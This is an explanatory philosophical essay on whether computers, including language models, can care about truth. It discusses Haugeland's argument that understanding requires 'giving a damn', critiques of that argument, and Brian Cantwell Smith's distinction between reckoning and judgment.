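# Whether computers can care about truth

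## What it would mean for a machine to care about truth

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a computer could care about truth. Some hold that a machine can calculate faultlessly and still understand nothing, because nothing matters to it, including whether its output is true. Others think that caring about truth depends only on how a system is organised and how it behaves, and they see no difference in principle between machines and people in this respect. The question is difficult partly because "caring about truth" can mean several things, some of which require little of a machine.

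The idea that a machine might reason is older than the computer. In "Of Reason and Science", the fifth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition), Thomas Hobbes called reason nothing but "reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. He applied this to words and laws as well as numbers. Logicians, he wrote, add two names to make an affirmation and two affirmations to make a syllogism, and lawyers add laws to facts to find what is right or wrong in the actions of private men. Yet Hobbes did not think that a correct total amounted to knowledge. He compared someone who accepts conclusions on an author's word to a householder who totals his bills without checking how the tradesmen arrived at them or what he is paying for. Such a person, he wrote, "does not know anything, but only believeth". He added that an account is not right just because a great many men have approved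 it.

The idea took three centuries to catch on. The philosopher John Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, put the delay down to three old puzzles. How could a mind, if it is not matter, move a body? How could the meaning of one thought guide the next, unless a little person inside the head understood them both? And how could anyone test a theory about thoughts, which nobody can observe? Chess-playing computers seemed to avoid all three puzzles. Their programs plainly cause physical moves, they follow rules with no inner reader to interpret them, and there is a definite answer about which steps they took.

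A computer, on Haugeland's definition, is an automatic formal system. It moves tokens according to rules that depend only on each token's type and position, never on its meaning. Logicians had already worked out rules that preserve truth, so that if you start with true statements and follow the rules, every statement you reach is also true. A machine that follows such rules can therefore produce truths without attending to what they mean. As Haugeland put it, if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Hobbes's remark had become a research programme, based on the hypothesis that people think in this way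 too. The programme had also shown that a machine with apparently no interest in truth could produce many true answers.

### Five relations to the truth

Suppose a thermometer in a kettle of boiling water shows 100°C, and a pocket calculator converts that figure to 212°F. A language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answers a typed question by printing that water boils at 100°C at sea level. A chemist measures the boiling point and writes it in a notebook. All four are correct, but being correct can involve much more in some cases than in others.

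To care about truth, a system must at least have states that can be true or false. Even a thermometer meets this requirement, since its reading is wrong if the bulb rests on the hot floor of a kettle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in which someone holds dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor, so the thermostat represents the room as colder than it is and mistakenly turns on the furnace.

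The mistake may not be the thermostat's own, though. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and Dennett and Haugeland (1987) describe two kinds in *Intentionality*. A sentence about Napoleon has derived intentionality because it is about him only if people who know of him use it that way. Original intentionality does not come from an interpreter or designer, and many philosophers think that human thoughts have it. Their example of the derived kind is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and later shipped to Panama. The quarter-balboa has the same weight and thickness as the quarter, so it puts the machine into the same internal state. But the balboa is now the right coin and the American quarter the wrong one, because the owners' purposes have changed, even though nothing inside the machine has. The thermometer is in the same position, since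 its maker decided that the height of a column of mercury would stand for temperature.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. Dennett and Haugeland say the most promising approach treats mental states as representations but denies that their aboutness is original in any special way. Haugeland, in the earlier essay, also gave a reason to doubt that a machine's symbols get their meaning entirely from interpreters. He imagined a machine that prints what looks like arithmetical gibberish in fifteen symbols. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the symbols' meanings, and nearly all leave gibberish, but one turns every sample line into a true equation. An interpretation that fits so well reflects some real relation between the machine and the numbers. Gareth Evans, quoted in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, also required an internal state to have appropriate connections with behaviour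 before he would call it true or false in a non-derivative way.

Truth-tracking means reliably producing true outputs, which takes more than having outputs that can be true or false. A broken thermometer gives false readings, so its outputs can be true or false, but it doesn't track the truth. The calculator reliably gives true outputs only when its inputs are true, and it can't supply or check those inputs itself. It converts 112.2°C to 233.96°F, but if a user mistypes the temperature as 121.2°C, it gives 250.16°F with no sign of an error.

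The language model also gets boiling points right most of the time. Its training begins with predicting text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that the model takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. After "The study found that" it might give 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women". The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make that token more probable. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), training maximises the sum of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}) over the positions t in the text. This formula has no term for truth, so training favours a true sentence over a false one only so far as the text makes the true one easier to predict, as it does for the boiling point of water.

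A further stage rewards the model for whole answers. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those preferences. Its scores serve as the reward, so the language model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. More recently, developers have also used simple rules that compare an answer with a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the example of a unit test, a short program that checks whether code does what it should. Preference rewards measure approval, which, as Hobbes would have recognised, does not make a sum right. Checked rewards come closer to measuring correctness, at least where somebody already has the answer or a way to test for it.

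A system may also correct its errors. The calculator cannot, so 250.16 stays on the display until somebody notices. An electronic thermometer could correct some of its errors if its designer had it check its reading against melting ice every morning and adjust its scale. The language model can withdraw "100°C" when the user mentions that the kettle is on a mountain. It is harder to tell whether a system revised its answer because of the error or because of the complaint. An observer can distinguish the two only when somebody complains about a correct answer.

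Caring about truth can also mean valuing it for its own sake. A kettle manufacturer may work hard to correct errors because wrong figures lose customers, but would accept a wrong figure that sold just as many kettles. A chemist who values truth for its own sake wants the right number even if nobody will ever use or check it. An observer may be unable to tell the two apart for years.

Caring about truth is easier to recognize when accuracy takes a lot of work, as it did in the history of the boiling point. Thermometer makers wanted to use boiling water as a fixed point, so they had to specify the conditions under which it would serve as one (Mapping Ignorance, *How scientists made temperature measurable*, 2026). Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher and a leading authority on thermometers, slowly heated water in a narrow-necked flask in a bath of oil. According to the University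 of Cambridge, the water would not boil normally, and its temperature varied, reaching 103°C. Dissolved air seemed to make water boil early, so De Luc spent four weeks shaking it out. He wrote that he "hardly ever put down" the flask except to sleep, to do business in town and to do things that needed both hands (University of Cambridge, *DeLuc boiling*). The airless water reached 112.2°C under normal pressure and then exploded into steam.

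De Luc could have written down 100 instead of spending four weeks with the flask. He may have wanted fame rather than truth. Such effort is good evidence that a person is committed to something, but weaker evidence of what that is. Still, philosophers have this sort of conduct in mind when they speak of concern for truth. They mean treating it as important to get things right, and so being willing to correct errors even when that takes sacrifice. A machine can have states that are true or false, track truth and correct many of its errors, but these abilities alone don't show that it has concern for truth in this sense.

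Functionalism makes it at least possible for a machine to care about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this is the view that what makes something a mental state of a given type depends on "the role it plays, in the system of which it is a part", whatever the system's material. A simple functionalist theory might say that pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends in turn to cause anxiety, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. Nerve fibres play that role in people, but silicon might play it in another system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice arguably counts as a mousetrap. Concern for truth would then be whatever state makes a system seek out evidence and give up claims that fail, even when doing so is difficult. The right behaviour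 alone would not be enough. A skilled actor can wince without being in pain, and a functionalist can say that a program that prints an apology whenever a user objects may likewise not care about truth.

### The argument for a gap

The case that computers fall short of understanding, however good their answers, has four premises:

1. Understanding requires answerability to the world. To understand what it says, a system must make claims whose correctness is settled by the things they are about.
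2. Answerability requires concern for truth.
3. Concern for truth requires a stake: something the system can gain or lose, for itself, by how things turn out.
4. Computers have no stake in anything.

If all four premises are true, computers do not understand what they say, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

The argument depends on what "answerability" means. On a thin interpretation, a thermometer in a kettle is answerable because the water's temperature determines whether it is right. But a thermometer cares about nothing, so premise 2 is false on this interpretation. Defenders need a thicker one, on which the system itself is bound by how things are, not merely held to a standard by its makers and users. Premise 1 then implies that understanding takes more than having true or false states, which needs its own argument. Brian Cantwell Smith offers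 one by contrasting reckoning, his word for manipulating representations without understanding what they are about, with judgment, which is committed to the world and defers to it. Haugeland defends premise 2 elsewhere under the phrase "giving a damn".

If commitment consists in answering to other speakers, premise 2 needs amending. On this view, speakers are bound by their claims because others can challenge them and hold them to what they said, and private devotion to the truth may be optional. Philosophers who see no gap in principle can reject premise 2 outright if a state's function is enough to make the state wrong when it misfires. Or they can accept premise 2 and deny premise 4, arguing that the right organisation would give a machine stakes of its own.

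Premise 3 draws on a common account of caring. In *The importance of what we care about*, Frankfurt (1982) described a person who cares about something as invested in it, so that they stand to lose if it suffers and to benefit if it does well. In a later passage, quoted in Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, he went further and wondered whether anything "entirely indifferent to itself" could be a person. But May (2024), in *Care and vulnerability*, asks whether someone could care about a thing without any sense of loss when it is under threat. If so, a system might care about truth with nothing at risk. Those who think that only living things have anything at stake defend premises 3 and 4 together, on the grounds that an organism, unlike a computer, falls apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A shorter argument connects stakes to understanding without relying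 on concern for truth: perhaps a system with no stake cannot pick out the few facts that are relevant in a situation.

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland thought premise 4 came close to assuming what it should prove, though it may look like the safest of the four. He set out the objection that nothing can genuinely mean what it says unless its beliefs and goals matter to it, and replied that whether computers are cold calculators is the very point in dispute. If people are machines of the relevant kind, some machines already care. The rewards used to train a language model do not settle whether it cares. A low score changes the model's parameters, but it remains an open question whether the model itself loses anything.

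Haugeland also distinguished two versions of such objections. The first is that a machine without caring is a hollow shell, however well it performs, just as a drink made from coal tar would not be wine, whatever it tasted like. The second is that machines will never even seem to have the full range of human common sense and values, just as nobody will get coal tar to taste like wine. He thought the second much more likely to succeed. It can be investigated by checking whether a given system acts as if it cared and, if it does not, whether its failures have a pattern.

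## Haugeland's argument that understanding requires caring

In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), published two years before *Semantic engines*, Haugeland asked what a computer would need to understand ordinary English. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on the essay, his test was whether a text enables the machine to answer the questions that it would enable competent people to answer. He thought machines would keep failing this test because "computers don't give a damn", a problem that had little to do with speed or memory.

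Haugeland's essay bases its conclusion that understanding requires caring on four "holisms", his word for the ways a reader must draw on a larger whole to make sense of a part. Lemelin (2025) reconstructs them in *Haugeland's understanding* to ask how well the argument holds up now that language models exist.

### Four kinds of holism

Haugeland set three conditions for believing a claim that a strange object is playing chess. We need a consistent way of telling what its inputs and outputs are, a reliable way of reading the outputs as chess moves, and a sceptic to play against it. The pieces could be bottle caps, since the rules are what make a piece a bishop. The game tests the claim because an output can be read as a queen's move only in light of the moves already made, and a bad translation would soon produce illegal or pointless moves. Haugeland called this the holism of intentional interpretation,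 and it applies to people too. An example from Lancaster University is a man who lies down in the middle of the road. He may be tired, protesting against heavy lorries, or convinced that he is a strip of asphalt, and an onlooker can choose among these explanations only by assuming a good deal about what else he believes.

Common-sense holism is harder to program. In the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", "it" could grammatically refer to either the raincoat or the bathtub. Readers take it to mean the raincoat without noticing the ambiguity, because they know that people put wet raincoats where they can drip. The rules of chess stay fixed during a game, but nobody can predict which piece of everyday knowledge the next sentence will require.

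In situation holism, the whole is a course of events that the reader has to piece together. A mystery novelist scatters clues among remarks that don't matter, and only the plot determines which words deserved care. Haugeland also used a comic tale in which Khoja looks down a well one evening, sees the moon there and fetches a hook on a rope to get it out. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and Khoja falls on his back. From the ground he sees the moon in the sky and is proud of his work. The story never mentions a reflection. To follow it, the reader has to keep track of both the actual situation and the one Khoja believes he is in.

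Haugeland introduced existential holism "with due trepidation", and illustrated it with examples of embarrassment, guilt and grief. In one, a friend's pet white rat used to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out in front of passers-by. A machine translating this story into German would have to choose among several words for "sheepish", some suggesting that a person is simple or stupid, others that she is bashful. To choose correctly, it would have to recognize that the woman was embarrassed, and Haugeland argued that embarrassment requires a sense of oneself that matters and that events can awkwardly compromise.

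In another of Haugeland's stories, Ralph asks Lucifer why he was thrown out of heaven. Lucifer has Ralph praise him for hours, until Ralph gets bored and suggests that they take turns. Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. The joke is that he passes off a cataclysmic betrayal as a small slip. Haugeland thought readers get it because they have felt guilty themselves and know the temptation to play down what they did. Haugeland also retold Aesop's fable of a farmer who cuts off a snake's tail in revenge after its bite kills his son. When the farmer offers to make peace, the snake refuses because neither of them can forget his loss.

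Only this one of the four holisms depends on the reader caring who they are. The other three, taken by themselves, do not seem to require it, since a reader might apply the rules of chess, remember what people do with wet raincoats or work out Khoja's mistake with complete indifference. In the story of the rat, the larger whole is the reader's own life as somebody who can be shamed. Haugeland located this holism "manifestly in the reader" rather than in the text. He held that it is essential to understanding any text that has meaning in the familiar sense, and so that only a being that cares about who it is can read at all. He also denied that researchers could put off such stories as literature until machines had mastered ordinary talk. He saw no difference in kind between the two, because most ordinary conversations are full of the same concerns.

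### Understanding embarrassment without feeling it

Plausibly, only someone with a self that matters to them can be embarrassed. But Haugeland also needs the claim that only someone who can be embarrassed can understand embarrassment, and this doesn't follow from the first. A doctor who has never had a migraine may know very well what migraines do to people, and may describe it better than most sufferers can.

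Haugeland repeated the claim in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), where he predicted that no system would understand discourse about people unless it shared what he called their "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that Haugeland had not shown that a system must simulate the processes behind ego involvement to understand it. The paper adds that even if such simulation is necessary, a system could simulate ego involvement without having any. A program might work out what an embarrassed person would notice and try to hide, and so choose the right German word, even though it had no reason to be embarrassed itself.

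Haugeland could reply to the second objection that some simulations are the real thing. A machine that simulates addition does add, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Perhaps ego involvement is more like addition. But then a computer could have ego involvement by running the right program, and the argument would give no reason to think that computers cannot understand. If ego involvement is more like the storm, the objection stands.

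In his draft review of the 1985 book (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disputed Haugeland's account of what the field claims, though he did not discuss ego involvement. On McCarthy's account, AI rests on the theory that intelligent behaviour can be realised computationally, which is weaker than the theory that intelligence is computation. He was willing to suppose that hormone levels settle some human decisions. In that case a programmer could add a digital simulation of the hormones, unless the processes were too extensive to simulate economically. For someone with McCarthy's aims, a missing ego is a problem only if it makes the behaviour worse. Haugeland had set the same standard in 1979, so his case depended on machines continuing to get such stories wrong.

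### Being wrong because of the things themselves

In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) and "Authentic Intentionality" (2002), Haugeland asked how anything can be about something else, even a rock or an electron, without getting its aboutness from elsewhere. This later argument does not depend on stories about people. He summarised his answer in an interview published in 2006, Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. A claim is about a thing only if it can get the thing right or wrong, and only if which it does depends on the thing itself. If claims could not fail, it would mean nothing to say that any of them succeeded.

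Agreement among people is not enough for objectivity. Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland's examples of greetings and dance steps. A proper greeting is whatever a community treats as one, so the whole community cannot be mistaken about it. But everybody could be mistaken about the boiling point of water. Haugeland saw "a fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that left no room for everyone to be consistently wrong.

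One person's ability to recognise things is not enough either. Someone might say "deer" on seeing deer, and also on seeing cows a long way off. If the word gets its meaning only from what prompts this person to use it, "deer" may simply mean "deer or distant cow", and calling a distant cow a deer is not a mistake. Walking up to the animal and calling it a cow does not by itself show that the first judgement was wrong, because nothing so far prevents an animal from being a deer at two hundred metres and a cow at ten. The two judgements conflict only if the person also holds that deer do not turn into cows. The closer judgement can then outweigh the distant one and show it to be wrong.

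Haugeland generalised from cases like this, arguing that people who investigate any domain of objects need both "mundane" skills of recognising, handling and measuring things and "constitutive" skills of telling whether the results fit together as the domain's standards require. In physics the standards are laws. McManus explains in *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of 'Dasein'* that laws constrain how the results of different experiments must be related. They must exclude results that an experimenter could still recognise if they occurred. For example, the claim that water under normal pressure always boils at 100°C excludes liquid water at 112.2°C, but anyone who can read a thermometer would recognise that result, and De Luc got it. A theory that excluded no results would run no risk of being wrong, which was Haugeland's objection to astrology.

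Haugeland argues that scientific laws can serve as standards only if someone insists that results accord with them and refuses to tolerate results that don't. If experimenters didn't care when results conflicted, or dropped a law at the first sign of trouble, no result could ever show another to be mistaken. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts couldn't possibly be a scientist. He concludes that answerability requires concern for truth, and Smith later developed this argument into his distinction between reckoning and judgment.

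Scientists can refuse to tolerate a conflict between theory and observation in two ways. An experimenter first suspects the experiment and checks it again for sloppy procedure. Haugeland called this ordinary responsibility. It means caring whether theory and observation agree, and it drives most of what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called problem-solving, the everyday research that scientists do within an accepted framework. This usually succeeds, but sometimes the conflict remains after every check, and scientists begin to suspect the framework itself. They then have a more profound responsibility, which is to face the possibility that they will have to give up the framework.

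These two demands are in some tension, because scientists who abandon laws too readily never test anything, while those who would never abandon them no longer let the world correct them. Haugeland described the freedom to give up a framework as a personal burden. He asked, "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" In this sense, a scientist's allegiance to a discipline is an existential commitment, which partly makes them who they are and which they can keep, fail or give up. Haugeland claimed only that some people must sometimes be ready to give up a framework, not that everyone must.

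Haugeland took much of this from Martin Heidegger, who used "care" (*Sorge*) in *Being and Time* to name the basic structure of Dasein, his term for the kind of being that people have. Care in this sense is not an emotion. Lemelin explains that it has three aspects: people find themselves in circumstances they did not choose, they understand themselves by what they might become, and they spend most of their time absorbed in present routines. Lemelin's example is a biologist studying cell division. The norms she inherits from her discipline and her hopes for her career both affect what she sees when she observes, and being right about the cell matters to who she is.

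Haugeland interpreted death, as Heidegger wrote about it, as the collapse of a way of life when the understanding behind it stops working. The biologist could survive this collapse and take up something else. The stake Haugeland had in mind is therefore the way of life rather than biological survival, and having needs is not enough to have that stake. According to Pedersen's review of *Giving a Damn*, a 2017 collection of essays on Haugeland, Joseph Rouse develops this point by arguing that an animal may want whatever it perceives as beneficial, but that this relation to things is narcissistic. Caring in Haugeland's sense involves letting things change one's view of what is possible.

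### Whether commitment leaves the world independent

Haugeland said that the standards of a domain constitute its objects, as the rules of chess constitute rooks. This suggests that what exists depends on what people have committed themselves to. Jackman illustrates the difficulty with the standard that cats are animals. If all the things we call cats turned out to have always been robots, most people would say that we had been wrong about cats. Jackman argues that on Haugeland's account the standard can't have been false, only unworkable, so it would turn out that there had never been any cats. Haugeland did write that to modify the constitutive skills "is to change the game itself". Beliefs raise a similar problem. If being rational is part of what it takes to be a belief, then nobody can have irrational beliefs, but almost everyone has some.

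Jackman thinks the standards should be open to error too. Scientists who revise them would then be correcting their idea of a game they had been playing all along. This seems right, and it barely weakens the argument about caring. Somebody still has to mind when results conflict, whether the fault lies in a measurement or in a law, and Jackman agrees that without commitment to some standards nobody could meaningfully question a finding. The objection counts against the idea that commitment makes objects what they are, but Haugeland could have given up that idea.

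McManus raises a problem about giving up a framework, since the results that refute it get their meaning from it. A cloud-chamber image, for instance, reveals nothing without a good deal of accepted physics. If scientists give up that physics, the results that refuted it seem to lose their meaning, and it is hard to see how those results could lead anyone to a better framework. McManus even asks whether the results showed anything in the first place. In his 2007 essay "Letting Be", Haugeland himself found it "a difficult and vexing problem" to say how the entities of Newton's physics relate to those of Einstein's.

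Pedersen reports a partial answer from Steven Crowell, who holds that on Haugeland's view things are still there when a framework breaks down, but no longer make sense. That would give us a world independent of our commitments, but it does not explain how anyone finds the next framework. Jackman's proposal does better because, if rival frameworks concern the same things, some skills of observing and measuring can survive the change from one to the other.

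It is also unclear how far the argument extends. Haugeland presented science as a special case, but McManus finds his brief attempt to extend the account to carpentry unconvincing. The account needs to extend beyond science because somebody who understands a remark about a raincoat has no laws at risk. Even within science, the argument shows at most that an enterprise like physics needs some people who care whether its results conflict. It doesn't follow that each person must care about everything they understand, since a bored student can follow a lecture on thermodynamics and get the problems right.

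### From "at present" to "incapable"

In 1979 Haugeland wrote that "Machines (at present) lack any personality", and inferred from this that nothing can really matter to them. The phrase "at present" left open whether future machines could be different. By 2006 he was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility. This broader claim needs an argument that covers all computers, including those not yet built.

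Haugeland said in the interview that people can choose whether to follow the rules that others give them, but a computer cannot refuse to execute whatever program has the highest priority, so long as the code is well formed. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to reply that someone who disobeys out of conscience is likewise just following a rule of higher priority. In his view, such a person is standing up and deciding who to be.

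That expresses a conviction more than it argues for one, and Haugeland had supplied an answer to it earlier in the interview. Pagondiotis had asked about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules written in English. Searle inferred that a computer following such rules would not understand Chinese either. Haugeland objected that nobody had suggested the processor would understand Chinese, and that the hope was that the whole system might. The same distinction applies to refusing. A processor cannot refuse its program, but people can refuse things even though their neurons cannot refuse to fire. Whether a system running on a processor can refuse what somebody asks of it, and mean it, remains an open question.

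Haugeland's account of science does not settle the question either. A program can compare two thermometers, repeat the measurement when they disagree and discard a model of the weather that keeps failing. Haugeland would presumably say that only the programmers mind the disagreement. He may be right about existing programs, but his argument then depends on the claim that computers have no stake in anything, and his account of science gives no independent reason to believe it. Heidegger's idea of care doesn't give one either, since he did not define Dasein as human. McManus stresses that the term is neutral about which species of animal has an understanding of being, and that human beings don't qualify automatically.

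Elsewhere in the interview Haugeland was more careful. When Pagondiotis asked whether there was an argument in principle that the older, symbol-manipulating AI could not have solved the problem of relevance, Haugeland said he didn't know. He also said that, "so far as we know", the original intentionality that rests on responsibility is distinctive of humanity. His evidence supports that hedge, and his hedge from 1979, better than it supports his confidence that no computer could take responsibility.

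### Lemelin's defence

By the time Lemelin took up the argument, language models could do much of what Haugeland had thought was hard. When asked about the raincoat sentence, ChatGPT answered that the raincoat was wet, and explained that a wet bathtub would have no clear link to the decision to leave the raincoat there. Lemelin adds that researchers, including some long-standing sceptics, have conceded that language models have beaten the best-known test of such ambiguities. He grants that today's models appear to meet all of Haugeland's requirements on interpretation, common sense and situation, and he sees no sign of a limit in principle on what they could output.

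That concession changes what a defender of Haugeland has to show. In 1979 Haugeland claimed that a machine that did not care would give wrong answers. If not caring puts no limit on how well a machine can answer, the defender must argue that the machine fails to understand even when it answers perfectly. Haugeland thought this the less promising kind of objection, and compared it with denying that a drink made from coal tar could be wine, however it tasted.

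Lemelin supports it by adapting a distinction that Matthew Boyle used to compare human perception with that of other animals. On an additive account, people perceive just as other animals do and also have reason. On a transformative account, reason changes perception itself, so people and other animals have different capacities that share only a general structure. Lemelin thinks that human reading and a model's processing of text are likewise different capacities that happen to have similar results. A functionalist would instead expect understanding to be like flying, which birds and aeroplanes both do, although only birds flap their wings.

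Lemelin matches three of the holisms in Haugeland's essay to the three aspects of Heidegger's care. The fixed rules of chess correspond to the present, common sense to an inherited past, and guessing where a mystery novel is heading to the future. In a person, he argues, past, present and future belong together in a single concern with one's own life, and existential holism is just this unity. He rejects the additive reading of the essay, in which each holism is a further benchmark for machines to meet and a sense of self is the last, though Haugeland's presentation naturally suggests it. So when Lemelin grants that language models have common sense, he means only that their answers look like those of someone who has it.

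This is a reasonable interpretation of Haugeland, whose remark that only a being that cares can read sounds transformative. It is weaker as an argument about machines. A functionalist could agree that caring runs through everything people understand and still ask why a machine could not have abilities that fit together in the same way. Boyle's distinction doesn't help answer that question, because it concerns what caring does to a being that has it and provides no way to tell which beings have it.

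Lemelin often concludes only that if language models do not exist in a caring way, they do not read. When he states outright that they are indifferent to what is at stake in language, he cites a news report of a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. Even if the allegation is true, it is evidence only about how one system behaved. People who care deeply also do terrible harm with what they say, and if bad conduct is evidence of indifference, good conduct should be evidence against it. Lemelin can hardly accept that, because he holds that a model might produce all the right outputs and still not care.

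Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) accepts Haugeland's diagnosis of existing computers but is more hopeful about later ones. It compares AI development to animal breeding. Breeders produced new traits long before anyone knew about genes, and human intelligence came from bits of protein that gave no hint of it. Developers who keep selecting the models that act most responsibly might therefore end up with one that gives a damn, even if nobody can say beforehand how it would work. Nothing in Haugeland's account of care rules this out. But developers can select only for what they can observe. The essay concedes that when a driverless car brakes for an obstacle, its apparent responsibility may be a useful illusion. Selecting for braking would favor such a car as much as one that was actually responsible.

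## Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who had spent fifteen years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, dedicated *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to Haugeland and adopted his complaint that computers don't give a damn. While Haugeland had argued mainly from stories and from science, Smith tried to say what is missing when a computer deals with an ordinary object.

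Smith called what computers do reckoning, Hobbes's word for reason as a whole. People can take a reckoning system's representations to be about something, but the system does not understand them and cannot hold them to account when they are wrong. Judgment is the kind of thought that can do both. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk in Copenhagen, Smith described it as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. His book also gives a more technical definition, which Keer (2022) quotes in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. It defines judgment as the understanding needed to take "objects to be objects", tell appearance from reality, and defer to the world when a representation fails to match it.

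### Islands on a map and in a photograph

Smith begins his argument with early AI, whose programmers supplied a list of objects and properties, along with rules for reasoning about them, and mistakenly assumed that the world came divided up in much the same way. He compared this to working from a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario. As the London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* explains, every island on the map has a clear outline. In an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water, it is hard to say where an island ends, or even how many there are. A program can apply logic to the map only after somebody has drawn it.

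Programs that started from a map could go badly wrong. Hauser's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that might recommend boiling an infected kidney, which would cure the infection but kill the patient. Neural networks start from something more like the photograph. They find weak correlations among huge numbers of variables, such as the pixels of an image, and Smith attributed their success to the detail they pick up, which no list of objects could capture. He was less happy that people then reduce the networks' output to crude categories again, as when a lender turns it into a credit score.

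Smith called finding objects in the photograph "registering" them, and he thought this was the most important thing intelligence does. Every way of registering the world leaves something out, so anyone who relies on one has to be ready for the world not to fit it. For example, one standard terminology for medical records classifies arteries as soft tissue, so it lists a ballooning aorta as a soft-tissue disorder. Doctors can work with this because they know about aortas as well as the terminology, and they know to trust the facts about aortas when the two conflict.

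Smith's book came out before today's chatbots. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, thinks its point applies especially to them, since they learn from text in which people have already done the registering. This is true, but it may be less damaging than it sounds, because children also get most of their concepts from people who already have them.

### What judgment requires

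According to Smith, a system with judgment must be oriented to the world, so that its thoughts concern things themselves and not just its own inputs. It needs a sense that something is at stake. It must be able to tell how things appear from how they are, and what is actual from what is merely possible, and both of these from what is impossible. Finally, it must be committed, meaning that it cares about these differences and holds itself to them.

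The requirement about impossibility is the easiest to illustrate. Wilson (2019), in *The promise of artificial intelligence*, quotes Smith's hope for systems that would "balk at what is impossible". A pocket calculator will convert −300°C to −508°F, though nothing can be colder than about −273°C. A programmer could easily make it show an error message for any temperature below that limit. A physicist who balks at the figure does more, because she understands what it would mean for something to be that cold. She can ask whether somebody misread the thermometer or left out a decimal point, and in an extreme case whether the physics is wrong.

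Commitment is meant to hold the other requirements together. Smith wrote that there must be a right and wrong for the system, and that the difference "must matter, to it". He also held that nothing can take an object to be an object unless it takes itself to be a knower. His reason seems to be that a system that didn't see itself as having a view could never suspect that its view was mistaken. But a program can easily represent itself. In the 1980s Smith had developed 3-Lisp, a "reflective" programming language whose programs can inspect and change their own workings as they run. He evidently did not think that this ability made them knowers.

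### The wrong stick in the slot

Smith uses the example of a USB stick to show what he thinks even a simple case of being oriented to an object involves. A user, Ana, clicks a button that tells her computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A. The computer copies the file to her stick, but this doesn't show that it was oriented to that stick. If a trickster had swapped in his own stick just before the computer obeyed, it would have copied the file to his instead. Smith says the computer would not notice the swap and has no way of understanding the two cases as different, because it cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fits the description at that moment.

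Ana can make this distinction. She used the description to pick out her own stick, and she still means that stick after the description has stopped fitting it. If she finds out about the swap, she will say that the file went to the wrong place, because she judges the result by the stick itself and not by the words she used to describe it. This is what Smith means by deferring to the object. The computer lacks that standard. It copied the file to the stick in slot A, as the command specified, so for the computer there was no error.

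The example also explains why Smith was not satisfied with giving the computer a body. Between early AI and the success of neural networks, several researchers argued that intelligence is "embodied, embedded, extended, enacted", meaning that it depends on a system's continual interaction with its surroundings. Smith thought this was important but not enough. At the moment of copying, the two sticks may have exactly the same effects on everything the computer can detect. One of them is Ana's because of its history, which includes Ana buying it and having it on her desk yesterday. A robot hand could grip the stick, but that contact would not reveal which of the two it was holding.

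On Smith's account, representations exist to deal with what lies beyond this sort of contact. Keer connects the example with Smith's earlier idea that representations work in the "middle distance", neither locked to a thing, as the computer is to its slot, nor cut off from it. Ana can keep thinking about her stick while it is in the trickster's pocket. Smith adds that representing things this way relies on a vast network of social practices. Ownership is presumably one of them, since it is hard to see how the stick could be Ana's if nobody owned anything.

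Smith's way of putting the point is a problem, because he asks how the computer could know the difference when there need be nothing to detect at the time, and Ana detects nothing when she looks at her screen either. If this showed that the computer was not oriented to her stick, it would show the same about her. Her advantage must lie in what she could make of the swap if she learned of it.

### Serial numbers and agents that check their work

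Many USB sticks report a serial number. A programmer could make the computer record the number of Ana's stick and refuse to copy her file to any other. This would stop the trickster until he found a stick that reported the same number. The computer would be using a longer description, "the stick in slot A with this number", but the wrong stick would satisfy that too. Each further check makes the description longer and the forgery harder, but the computer still has only a description.

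A good enough copy would fool Ana too, since she recognises her stick by its colour, a scratch and where she left it. So Smith can't reasonably require a system to detect every forgery, but he can require it to treat its tests as evidence about which stick this is, not as what makes it the right stick. The simple program fails this requirement because it treats having the right number as all there is to being Ana's stick.

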